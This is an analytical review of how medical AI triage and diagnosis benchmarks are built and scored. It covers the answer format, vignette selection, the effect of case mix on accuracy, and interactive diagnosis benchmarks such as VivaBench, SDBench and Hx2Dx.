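| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | Less urgent | Less urgent, both runs |

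On the prompt that produced the headline, removing the letters did not correct any model's answer, and GPT-5.2 went from the right answer to a wrong one. In a wider check of all 16 versions of the symptoms-only asthma prompt, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time with letters. Similarly, on the ketoacidosis prompt, four of the five models chose emergency care with the letters, and several gave less urgent advice without them. There were very few runs, one with the instructions and two without. The version in the table also included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, which may have pulled the answers towards less urgent care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues fairly describe the effect as varying by model and case, but the title of their paper is stronger than these results support.

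The wording of a case mattered as much as the use of lettered answers. The models first answered three versions of the new asthma case with letters. They recommended emergency care in 10 of 25 replies to the structured version, 12 of 25 replies to the version in a patient's everyday language, and all 25 replies to the version as short as a quick message to a chatbot. One possible reason is that the short version had fewer reassuring details, which ChatGPT Health's explanations relied on heavily. Across all 17 scenarios, however, accuracy was lower on the shortest versions (61%) than on the structured ones (68%), although that difference could be due to chance.

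Fraile Navarro and colleagues then compared the exam format with patient-style messages and free-text replies across the whole set. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, up 14.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, up 10.6, the two models for which the letters had made no difference in the asthma experiment. The three models with the dramatic asthma results changed by between −0.6 and +4.1 points. Much of the overall improvement therefore probably came from something other than the letters. The researchers also removed the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), which may explain it.

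The study has other limits. Claude Opus 4.6 and another language model wrote the scenarios under the direction of one author, who checked them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the free-text replies, so each graded its own answers as well as those of other models. The two judges agreed 94.7% of the time. On three replies to the original ketoacidosis prompt, however, one judge chose the most urgent category and the other chose the least urgent. Such a large gap is hard to explain as a difference in judgment. The judges may have mixed up the letters, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues used A for emergency care and Ramaswamy and colleagues used A for staying at home. A clinician could have quickly resolved the disagreement by reading the three replies.

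Ramaswamy and colleagues had answered some of these objections before the Australian paper appeared. During peer review, a referee suggested letting the tool reply freely and sorting the replies into categories afterwards. They responded that they had chosen letter answers deliberately, to make scoring reproducible and leave less room for interpretation. They acknowledged that they had not tried any other wording of the prompt, and listed the forced choice as a limitation. They also argued that their vignettes were a best case, because if the tool under-triaged emergencies when the information was complete and well organised, it was unlikely to do better with what patients type.

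According to DHInsights, OpenAI objected that people are meant to use ChatGPT Health over several messages, adding context as they go, rather than for a verdict on a single prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues agree, and add that patients also misdescribe their symptoms, so nobody can predict whether real conversations would produce more or less under-triage. Their experiments also used single messages, so they provide no evidence about what a follow-up question would change.

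One of the Mount Sinai findings does not depend on the multiple-choice format. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line's number when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven such scenarios in two versions each, and the banner appeared for 4 of the 14 vignettes. It appeared more reliably for one patient who had not thought of a method than for others who had. Requiring the model to choose among four options does not explain this pattern, because the banner comes from the platform. However, a conversation in a patient's own words might trigger it differently.

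For the triage result, neither team ran the simple experiment of giving ChatGPT Health the same emergencies with and without the letters and having clinicians read the replies.

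## How closely do written cases resemble the patients who seek care?

A score also depends on which patients the benchmark includes. Vignette writers choose some kinds of patient over others and simplify their cases, so the patients they describe can differ a good deal from the people who visit a doctor or type their symptoms into a phone.

### What selection and editing do to a case

Two of the Semigran cases show the usual style. A 67-year-old woman with chronic lung disease has "worsening dyspnea" and coughs up "green, purulent sputum". A 30-year-old man with a sore eyelid has "localized tenderness to palpation and erythema". Few patients would write any of these phrases. The second case also includes examination findings, since somebody has already pressed the man's eyelid, located the redness near the lid margin and checked that the rest of the eye is normal. A patient typing at home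 could supply very little of that information.

Vignette writers also simplify the patient's health. The general practitioners who wrote the 139 vignettes that El-Osta and colleagues used in 2022 assumed that no patient was pregnant or had a long-term condition such as diabetes or high blood pressure. Testers who entered these cases into a symptom checker were told to answer its follow-up questions as if the patient did not smoke, was not obese, took no medication and had not recently had sex. Doctors also see patients with several diagnoses and prescriptions, any of which may be causing a new symptom.

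Hindsight affects which details a written case includes. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* points out that clinicians mostly write cases afterwards, when they know the diagnosis and the test results, and therefore which details mattered.

The choice of diseases is also uneven. In the Semigran set, a case of tetanus counts as much as a viral cold. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a review of 56 medical benchmarks of various kinds, found that 16 covered diseases of the muscles, bones and joints, 15 covered skin diseases, 14 covered respiratory diseases, and none covered conditions that begin around birth. The specialties with the most benchmarks tended to have well-structured data and clearly defined tasks, which suggests that convenience, as well as medical need, influenced the choice.

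These changes don't all shift scores in the same direction. Removing irrelevant complaints and second illnesses probably makes a case easier, but adding rare diseases makes a set harder. The style of a set alone is therefore not enough to tell whether models score higher on it than they would on real patients.

### What a positive answer is worth

How far a model's answer can be trusted depends on how common the condition is, even if the model's skill stays the same. Suppose a model recognises 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly classes 90% of other cases as less urgent (its specificity). The table shows the results for 900 people if 15 in 45 have emergencies, as in the Semigran vignettes, and if 2 in 45 do, as in a set of real patients' posts described below.

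| | 15 in 45 are emergencies | 2 in 45 are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies among 900 people | 300 | 40 |
| Emergencies the model recognises | 270 | 36 |
| False alarms | 60 | 86 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 82% | 30% |
| Emergencies among people it reassures | 30 of 570 (5.3%) | 4 of 778 (0.5%) |

The share of alarms that are real is the positive predictive value. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a proportion *p* of emergencies, it equals *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). As *p* falls, the group without emergencies grows, and false alarms eventually outnumber real ones. In the right-hand column, seven in ten people whom the model sends to the emergency room don't need to be there, but the model is much more reliable when it classifies a case as not an emergency.

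The model's overall accuracy is 90% in both columns, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would not show the change. Keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed is also optimistic, because both could change with the patients. A textbook heart attack, for example, is easier to recognise than one that a patient describes as a bit of indigestion.

### Brunswik's representative design

The psychologist Egon Brunswik worked on a general version of this problem in the mid-twentieth century. In his account, a person making a judgement usually cannot observe what matters, such as how urgently someone needs care, and has to infer it from cues such as age, pain and breathlessness, none of which is a certain sign of it. Brunswik recommended representative design, which means sampling test cases from the situations to which the researcher wants the result to apply. This keeps the natural correlations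 among the cues, and between the cues and the answer.

Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, give the example of chest pain with shortness of breath. These symptoms most likely mean a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. If a vignette writer spreads ages evenly across the cases, or changes 85 to 20 and leaves everything else the same, age no longer predicts the diagnosis as well as it does in real patients. A model that takes age into account may then score lower, even though using age would help it diagnose real patients.

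Written cases can also make findings appear together more often than they do in real patients. The invented embolism case combines the long flight, the swollen calf and the sudden breathlessness. Many real patients with an embolism have not flown recently and have no visible leg swelling, and most people with a sore calf after a flight do not have a clot in their lungs. A model that had learned only the textbook combination would do better on vignettes than in a clinic.

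The alternative is systematic design, in which the researcher changes one detail and holds the others fixed, so that a change in the model's advice can be attributed to that detail. The test of ChatGPT Health in January 2026 did this by varying whether friends or family played down the symptoms. Real cases differ in many ways at once, and Kopka and colleagues accept that results from them are harder to explain.

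### Forty-five patients' posts against the Semigran cases

To build a representative set, Kopka and colleagues used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and volunteer physicians reply. They collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023, removed duplicates and posts of more than 1,000 characters, and sampled the rest at random. They reviewed 526 posts to find 45 suitable cases. They used quotas to keep the mix of symptoms close to what people had entered into an existing symptom checker, so the set has five cases of muscle or bone pain and one of chest pain. They corrected typing errors and standardised units but otherwise kept the patients' wording. Two physicians independently judged whether each case needed emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care, and settled disagreements by discussion.

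The researchers compared results on these cases with results on the 45 Semigran cases for three groups: 198 people without professional medical training, each of whom judged 20 of the new cases; 12 symptom-checker apps; and five language models available in November 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2, PaLM 2, Pi and Claude 2). They ran the models on both sets but took the Semigran results for laypeople and apps from earlier studies. The table gives the percentage of correct triage answers, with the new cases first and the Semigran cases second.

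| | Laypeople | Apps | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 62.4 / 60.9 | 67.8 / 48.9 | 67.6 / 57.8 |
| Emergencies | 78.6 / 67.5 | 75.0 / 54.4 | 50.0 / 66.7 |
| Non-emergencies | 73.2 / 68.4 | 76.4 / 60.6 | 95.3 / 88.0 |
| Self-care | 34.6 / 46.7 | 46.8 / 31.7 | 6.2 / 18.7 |

In this comparison, the models scored about 10 points lower on the expert-written cases than on the other set, and the apps about 19 points lower. Laypeople scored about the same on both. The software results go against the usual complaint that expert-written cases are too neat and therefore inflate software's scores.

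For the models, nearly all of the difference comes from the case mix. The new set has 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care cases (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026, *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*), while the Semigran set has 15 of each. The new set therefore has twice as many non-emergencies, the cases on which the models were already most accurate. If the models had kept their Semigran accuracy at each level of urgency, they would have scored (2 × 66.7 + 30 × 88.0 + 13 × 18.7) / 45, or 67.0%, on the new mix. They actually scored 67.6%, so the patients' posts were not generally easier for them.

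The five models did well on those cases largely because they recommended seeing a doctor for almost everything. A program that always gave this advice would score 67% on the new set and 33% on the Semigran set. The models therefore did barely better than that program on the more realistic cases and much better on the textbook ones. Their score of 67.6% may still be a fair estimate of how often their advice would match a physician's among people who post on such a forum, but it is poor evidence that they could distinguish patients who need different advice.

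The same calculation raises the apps' accuracy only from 48.9% to 52%, so the change in mix explains about 3 points of their 19-point gain. The apps improved at every level of urgency. However, the Semigran results dated from 2020, and the companies may have improved their apps by the time two students entered the new cases in late 2023 and early 2024. Kopka and colleagues also counted a new case as correct if either student got the right advice, which gave each app two chances.

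The rankings also changed on the new set. Drugs.com fell from first among the apps to joint seventh, and NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first, on a score that adjusts for the difficulty of the cases each app answered. Among the models, GPT-4 stayed first and Llama 2 rose from last to second. The changes in the models' ranking mean little, because their accuracy on the new set had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, or about one case.

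Two emergencies are far too few to show whether a model is safe. The models' 50% on these cases is five correct answers out of ten, since each of the five models answered both. The reference answers for the other 43 cases are also open to dispute, because the physicians judged from a short post and could not examine the patient or find out what happened next. Kopka and Feufel (2024) report in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* that all five models got nine of the cases wrong, and that self-care cases were the main difficulty. Some of the models' wrong answers may have been reasonable caution about a stranger on the internet.

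The sample is also less natural than "real patients" suggests. Kopka and colleagues rejected posts that needed a photograph, gave too little detail or described a problem that a doctor had already seen. Reddit users are also not typical of everyone who falls ill. Other sources have their own biases, though. Hospital records, for example, leave out everyone who decided to stay at home.

### Newer models on the same posts

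In the 2026 study, Kopka and colleagues gave the 45 posts to 22 OpenAI models, ten times each, between January 2025 and January 2026. o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored highest at 74%, and GPT-4.1 nano scored lowest at 44%. Newer models did no better overall. Self-care cases accounted for 70% of all errors, although some reasoning models had improved on them, and o4-mini-high scored 48% on these cases.

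GPT-5.2 with reasoning, tested in January 2026, got 217 of its 450 answers wrong, and all but one of those answers were too cautious. Its accuracy was 52%, well below the 67% it would have scored by always recommending a doctor. At most 130 of the errors can have been on self-care cases, so the model must also have sent dozens of non-emergency cases to the emergency room.

The prompt may partly explain the result. It defined an emergency as a reason to call 911 or go directly to the emergency room, and its example of non-emergency care was seeing a doctor in the next week. A recommendation to be seen the same day didn't clearly fit either category, which was also a problem in the ChatGPT Health test. The result shows that models can score badly on patients' own descriptions, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 was worse than its predecessors at judging urgency.

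### The person at the keyboard and the answer key

Even with a fixed vignette, the result can depend on who enters it. El-Osta and colleagues had six people with no medical background enter the same 139 cases into one symptom checker, Healthily. Agreement between the six sets of results was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. For triage advice, kappa was 0.48 overall and only 0.29 for urgent cases, where differences matter most.

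A symptom checker may ask for details that the vignette doesn't include, so the person entering the case has to guess or choose the nearest option. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, argue that accuracy in these studies depends on the tester as well as the software, and that a handful of testers is too few to separate the two effects. With a language model, a researcher can avoid this problem by pasting in the whole case, but patients have to decide what to type.

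The answer key made an even larger difference. Three general practitioners who had not seen the original answers judged 45, 38 and 83 of the same vignettes to need urgent care, compared with 32 in the original key. When El-Osta and colleagues combined both sets of opinions into a new key, the share of Healthily's triage advice counted as correct rose from 43.3% to 61.9%, although the advice had not changed. One reason is that the original key based urgency on the most likely diagnosis, while the new key used the most severe one. A patient with probable indigestion and a possible heart attack would not need urgent care under the first rule but would under the second.

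These results, from a study that Healthily funded, support a narrower conclusion than the one El-Osta and colleagues drew against vignettes in general. Real patients' descriptions also need an answer key, and physicians could disagree about those just as much. The findings on urgency are a reason to publish how the key was set and how much the people who set it disagreed, whatever the source of the cases.

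### Cases written in Kenya and Rwanda

A set of cases written in one country may also leave out what makes diagnosis difficult in another. For the Kenyan benchmark, Mwaniki and colleagues asked 145 nurses in three counties to write cases from their own practice, which produced 7,606 scenarios. Physicians graded 507 of them, including 46 on the care of newborns, which was missing from all 56 benchmarks in the 2025 review, and 46 on emergency care after gender-based violence. The cases are in English, which many of the nurses use at work but did not grow up speaking. The grading also considered suitability to the setting, because a rural clinic may not stock the correct drug.

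A companion study in Rwanda shows the effect of disease frequency more directly. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions that 101 community health workers had recorded aloud in Kinyarwanda. Of these, 1,133 (one in five) were about malaria. Textbooks for European or American doctors usually describe malaria in patients who have recently travelled abroad. A model that considered malaria only in such patients would miss it in much of Rwanda, where it is a common cause of fever.

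Meditron-70B, a model adapted for medicine, produced unusable answers when prompted with the Rwandan cases in Kinyarwanda, a failure that English cases could not have revealed. The other four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, lost an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale and still scored higher than local clinicians.

The models also did well on local cases in Kenya. In July and August 2025, the five models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5 for following medical guidelines, while the clinicians averaged 2.86. OpenAI's o3 also scored higher than the clinicians on suitability to the setting, at 4.86 against 4.33. But the prompt told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and use local guidelines, while the clinicians were to answer as if advising a nurse. More than half of the clinicians had under a year's experience. The clinicians wrote a median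 of 100 words, against 377 to 1,015 for the models. Mwaniki and colleagues say the two tasks were not equivalent, and that a short answer may reflect sensible assumptions about what a nurse already knows.

Neither study also tested the same models on imported cases with the same grading, so neither shows how much the local cases raised or lowered scores. The closest evidence is from exam questions. *AfriMed-QA* (2024) collected 15,000 questions from medical schools in 16 African countries and tested 30 models, which scored clearly lower on its multiple-choice questions than on questions from the US licensing exam. Those models are now old, and the later results from Kenya and Rwanda show no sign of a collapse on local material, at least in English.

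Locally written cases are also selected. The Rwandan team rejected 1,534 of 7,143 submissions, partly because they lacked information a clinician would need, and the Kenyan team also dropped incomplete cases. But health workers still have to ask for advice when their account of a sick child is incomplete. Ten of the twelve categories in the graded Kenyan set had 46 cases each, so the proportions, like those in the Semigran set, are a poor guide to how often each problem occurs.

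### The case for unrepresentative sets

A random sample of patients is a poor way to test whether a model recognizes rare, dangerous conditions. If a condition accounts for one consultation in 1,000, a random set of 45 cases has about a 4% chance of including it, and collecting 20 examples would take around 20,000 consultations. A vignette writer can produce 20 in a week and include the early, mild and misleading forms that a model is most likely to miss.

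Past mistakes are another good source of cases. Those in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* help show whether software repeats the errors, though they cannot be used to estimate average accuracy. Kopka and colleagues also defend constructed cases for questions such as whether a tool still recognises a disease after someone adds an unrelated symptom. They recommend choosing cases to suit the intended use, and they acknowledge that their own set probably leaves out rare and atypical presentations.

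Researchers can use a deliberately unbalanced set to measure accuracy at each level of urgency, then weight the results by how often each level occurs among the people who will use the tool, as in the calculation that turned the models' 57.8% into 67%. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* offers a framework that attaches such weights to individual cases. But weighting corrects only the proportions. If every heart attack in the set has crushing chest pain, weighting won't reveal how a model handles a patient who says the pain feels like indigestion.

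## What changes when the model must gather the findings itself?

Before anyone could write the case of the woman with the pulmonary embolism, a doctor had to find out everything in it. She might have arrived saying only that she couldn't catch her breath. To get from there to the finished text, the doctor had to think of:

- asking when the breathlessness began, and whether it came on suddenly
- asking about pain, and whether breathing in makes it worse
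- asking about recent travel, surgery or time spent in bed
- asking about heart disease, lung disease and regular medicines
- measuring her pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation
- looking at both calves and listening to both lungs

Most doctors could do all this in a few minutes. But neither a flight nor a calf is obviously connected to breathing, and a doctor who suspected a panic attack might have asked about stress at work and never heard about the flight. The doctor would also have to choose the next test, usually a CT scan of the arteries in the lungs, which can show the clot.

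The writer of a static case has already gathered the findings and left out the questions that led nowhere. Presenting the case in set stages still leaves little of this work to the model. In the staged MSD Manual cases, for example, no model had to decide to ask for an examination.

### Turning a written case into a consultation

To test this part of diagnosis, researchers hide most of the case and let the model ask for it. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, did this with 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, splitting each one into four parts. The woman's case would split like this:

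| Part | Who has it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | The model being tested | A 58-year-old woman with shortness of breath |
| Patient script | The simulated patient | Sudden start three hours ago, sharp pain on breathing in, long flight, sore calf, no earlier heart or lung disease |
| Register of results | The data agent | Pulse, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation, swollen left calf, clear lungs |
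| Reference diagnosis | The judge | Pulmonary embolism |

On each turn, the model can ask the patient a question, request an examination or test, or commit to a diagnosis. A language model plays the patient and answers only the question, briefly and in everyday words. The data agent looks up each requested result and reports a test as unavailable if the original doctors never did it. After 50 turns, the model must name a diagnosis. The judge, also a language model, compares the model's diagnosis with the reference.

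Some benchmarks combine the patient and the register into one "gatekeeper" that has the full text. With either design, researchers can also test the model with the complete case given at once, then subtract its interactive score from that score. The difference estimates how much accuracy the model loses when it must gather the findings itself.

### CRAFT-MD and VivaBench

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version called CRAFT-MD on 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from US licensing-exam questions. One language model played the patient from the text of the vignette, the tested model asked questions until it gave a diagnosis, and a third model graded the diagnosis. Medical experts checked a sample of the conversations. All four main models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-v2-7b and LLaMA-2-7b) did worse in conversation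 than with the full vignette, though they are now several generations old. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, with and without four answers to choose from.

| What GPT-4 received | Four choices | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A one-paragraph summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The original vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |

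Asking questions improved GPT-4's accuracy, and doubled it when there were no answer choices. Rewriting the conversation as a paragraph added about 4 points with answer choices and less than 1 point without them. Most of the remaining loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from findings that never came up in the conversation, rather than from GPT-4's difficulty piecing together what the patient had said.

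However, that isn't entirely due to GPT-4's questions. The model was prompted to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, and it couldn't examine anyone or order a test. In the example Johri and colleagues print, a man has blisters that survive a light touch but break under firmer pressure. A doctor discovers this by pressing the blisters, but a patient who hadn't pressed them couldn't report it.

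*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) describes VivaBench, which lets the model examine and test the patient as well. A viva voce is an oral exam in which a medical student asks an examiner for findings and works towards a diagnosis. The dataset has 990 published case reports that passed physician review, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 1,152. The model first takes a history, requests examination findings and gives a provisional diagnosis. It then orders laboratory tests and scans and gives a final diagnosis.

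Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models. It put the exact diagnosis first in 17% of cases after the history and examination, in 35% after the tests, and in 69% when it received all the information at once. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15%, 32% and 63%. The other four models scored between 26 and 44 percentage points lower after the interactive exam than with full information.

The models often stopped gathering findings very early. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 4.4 requests for history and examination findings and 2.3 for tests, and DeepSeek-R1 made 2.0 and 1.5. These are low numbers for a consultation, even if one request covered several findings. Chiu and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures, and it attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to settling on a diagnosis too soon and 90 to inadequate testing. The models also ordered some very specialised tests, including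 genetic ones, and Chiu and colleagues suspect the models learned of these from academic texts.

The drop in scores on VivaBench may overstate how badly the models interview. The case reports are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and the full text gives it much more to recognise than the answers to a few questions do. Some of the 69% could therefore reflect recall, which the interactive version made harder.

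### SDBench and MAI-DxO

SDBench, a benchmark from Microsoft, also counts what the tests would cost. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 304 consecutive CPCs from 2017 to 2025, and *Science* published the study in October 2026. The doctor or model being tested starts with a summary of two or three sentences and can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

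The gatekeeper was OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the complete case, including the diagnosis. It followed rules written by physicians and refused vague requests, so a user had to order a complete blood count, for example, rather than "blood work". Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct, on the grounds that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the answers, half from the AI system and half from doctors. Their agreement with o3 (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 for the system's answers and 0.87 for the doctors'. In most of the disagreements, the physicians thought o3 had scored too strictly.

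Each case costs $300 per visit plus the price of every test. A run of questions counts as one visit, which ends when the user orders a test. Software converts each order into US billing codes and looks up the price in a large health system's 2023 list. Once a visit has started, asking the woman about her flight would add nothing to the bill, while a needless brain scan would add a lot. Unnecessary tests therefore count against a model, which they did not in the Grey Matters cases.

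Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions that organises how an existing model works through a case. The model plays five doctors in turn. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with probabilities, and another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks for errors and inconsistencies. After this debate, the system asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this process with the usual approach of analysing all the symptoms and results together.

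The preprint gives these results:

| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nearly all of the lead over physicians came from o3 itself. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but cut the cost by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

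One case shows where the savings came from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, it considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

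The 21 physicians behind the 19.9% score were all generalists from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years of experience. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other source of medical information, partly because the original cases are online, and asked them to complete as many cases as they could. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Few doctors would try to solve a CPC that quickly without looking anything up. The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. That difference doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

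The version in *Science* has a fairer comparison because it includes physicians who could look things up. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives MAI-DxO's accuracy on the NEJM cases as 83%. Generalist physicians scored 22% without reference materials, close to the preprint's figure, and 36% with textbooks and web search. Looking things up raised the doctors' accuracy by 14 percentage points, so the system's score went from nearly four times theirs to a little over twice. The preprint banned web search because it could lead doctors to the published case. If that happened here, which it might have for some of them, 36% slightly overstates the doctors' diagnostic ability.

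According to the same report, TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult in a real hospital. Nori and colleagues had made a similar point in the preprint, asking whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

The published study also adds more typical cases, from patients admitted through US emergency departments. According to *SDBench*, the project website by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the benchmark's second case set comes from MIMIC, a research collection of anonymised hospital records, and its cases read more like discharge summaries than like CPCs. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians did better than on the NEJM cases, as one would expect with more typical patients, but MAI-DxO did not, so its lead fell from 47 points to 33.

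One possible reason is that the reference diagnosis in a hospital record is often less certain than in a CPC, which limits the score anyone can achieve. Another is that the underlying model had seen some of the NEJM cases in training. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the system's gains depend heavily on the underlying model and are limited in emergency cases. For those patients, the choice of model may matter more than the panel of five doctors.

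Microsoft AI announced these results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The company is also starting a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which would test the system on patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

### What the simulation gets wrong

In all of these tests, the findings still come from a case edited by someone who knew the diagnosis, so the opening summary can already contain a good clue. One SDBench case begins with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around the tonsil, has not improved with antimicrobial drugs. The failure of the drugs makes an ordinary infection less likely before the model has asked anything. Discharge summaries can contain similar clues because they, too, are written after the diagnosis.

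CPC patients are also all seriously ill. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the NEJM set has no healthy people or harmless conditions, so they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who was well. Emergency admissions are more ordinary cases, but they leave out the people whom doctors examined and sent home. In practice, much of the skill is deciding when a patient with a symptom such as chest pain needs no more tests.

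No written case can include every result a model might request. Nori and colleagues first had the gatekeeper reply that missing results were unavailable, but found that this revealed which tests the original doctors had ordered and discouraged other reasonable approaches. They then had it invent realistic results without disclosing that they were invented. Ravenda and colleagues' data agent never invents results, which keeps out false findings but again gives the model hints about which tests the doctors ordered. VivaBench returns normal values for standard laboratory tests that the case leaves out and reports other tests as unavailable.

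Because the SDBench gatekeeper knows the diagnosis, the results it invents may fit that diagnosis better than real results would. Suppose a model ordered a heart ultrasound for the woman, which her case doesn't mention. A large embolism can strain the right side of the heart, so a gatekeeper trying to be consistent with the diagnosis might report that strain, even though her real scan could easily have been normal. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some with real findings and some with invented ones, flagged only eight as possible problems and decided that none revealed the diagnosis. Their review is reassuring about obvious leaks, but it can't show that the invented results match what the patients' tests would have found, because nobody did those tests.

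Simulated patients are also unusually good at answering questions. They don't forget when the pain started, lose track of their medicines or contradict what they told the nurse. SDBench's gatekeeper answers questions about the history in clinical language and doesn't attempt to sound like a real patient. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 30 clinicians to rate the realism of 50 conversations without telling them which were simulated. Conversations with a simulated patient scored higher on average than a reference set adapted from real consultations. Such ratings show that the dialogue seems natural to clinicians, but not that sick people talk that way.

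In one respect, though, simulated patients are harder to interview than real ones. Those in *Hx2Dx* never volunteer anything, because Ravenda and colleagues wanted to reward models for asking good questions. The woman with the embolism might well have mentioned her flight without being asked. Interactive scores could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well models would do in real conversations, and only studies with real users can show which.

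### Has the gap narrowed?

The direct comparisons give little sign of it. These are the results for models that took the same cases in both forms:

| Benchmark and model | Complete case | Interactive | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD (2025), GPT-4, free text | 48.6% | 26.4% | 22.2 |
| VivaBench (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 35% | 34 |
| *Hx2Dx* (2026), GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 |
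| *Hx2Dx* (2026), GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 |
| *Hx2Dx* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 |

The cases and marking differ between rows, so the rows can't be read as a trend over time. Ravenda and colleagues, for example, counted partly correct diagnoses as successes, while the VivaBench figures count only exact matches. Still, all seven models in the November 2026 study lost at least 24.8 points. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) also reports that success fell by about 20% on average, and substantially even for GPT-5, the strongest model it tested. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that strong scores on complete cases do not reliably carry over when a model has to seek out the evidence.

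Ravenda and colleagues also tested whether the models were failing to ask the right questions or failing to interpret the answers. They took GLM 5.3 Flash's conversations, removed its diagnoses, and had the other models finish the cases. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 47.4% to 56.3%, slightly above GLM's own score. The weaker models had evidently been missing findings they could have used. But even with GLM's questions, GPT-6 Luna scored 27.6 percentage points lower than it did on the complete cases, so GLM, the best interviewer in the study, had also missed a lot of information.

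Some of that shortfall may come from the rules. Each turn allowed one question or test, and GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns in a typical case. It then had to give an answer, even if it had not gathered enough information. SDBench, by contrast, lets a model order several tests at once. The complete cases in *Hx2Dx* also include every investigation the original team did, and a late one, such as a biopsy, can all but establish the diagnosis.

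Most of the models in *Hx2Dx* were small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of 2026 appear to do better. Fang and colleagues tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians, with a simulated patient and a set of clinical tools. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, in 66.4%. Accuracy on the complete cases can't exceed 100%, so having to gather findings could have lowered the two Claude models' scores on this benchmark by at most 9.3 points, compared with 25 to 37 points in *Hx2Dx*.

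Fang and colleagues also tested some models on a one-message version of the consultations, which gave only the intake information, such as symptoms, history and medicines. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in the consultation, where it could also order tests. Because the one-message version wasn't a complete case, this difference doesn't show that asking questions is better than reading one.

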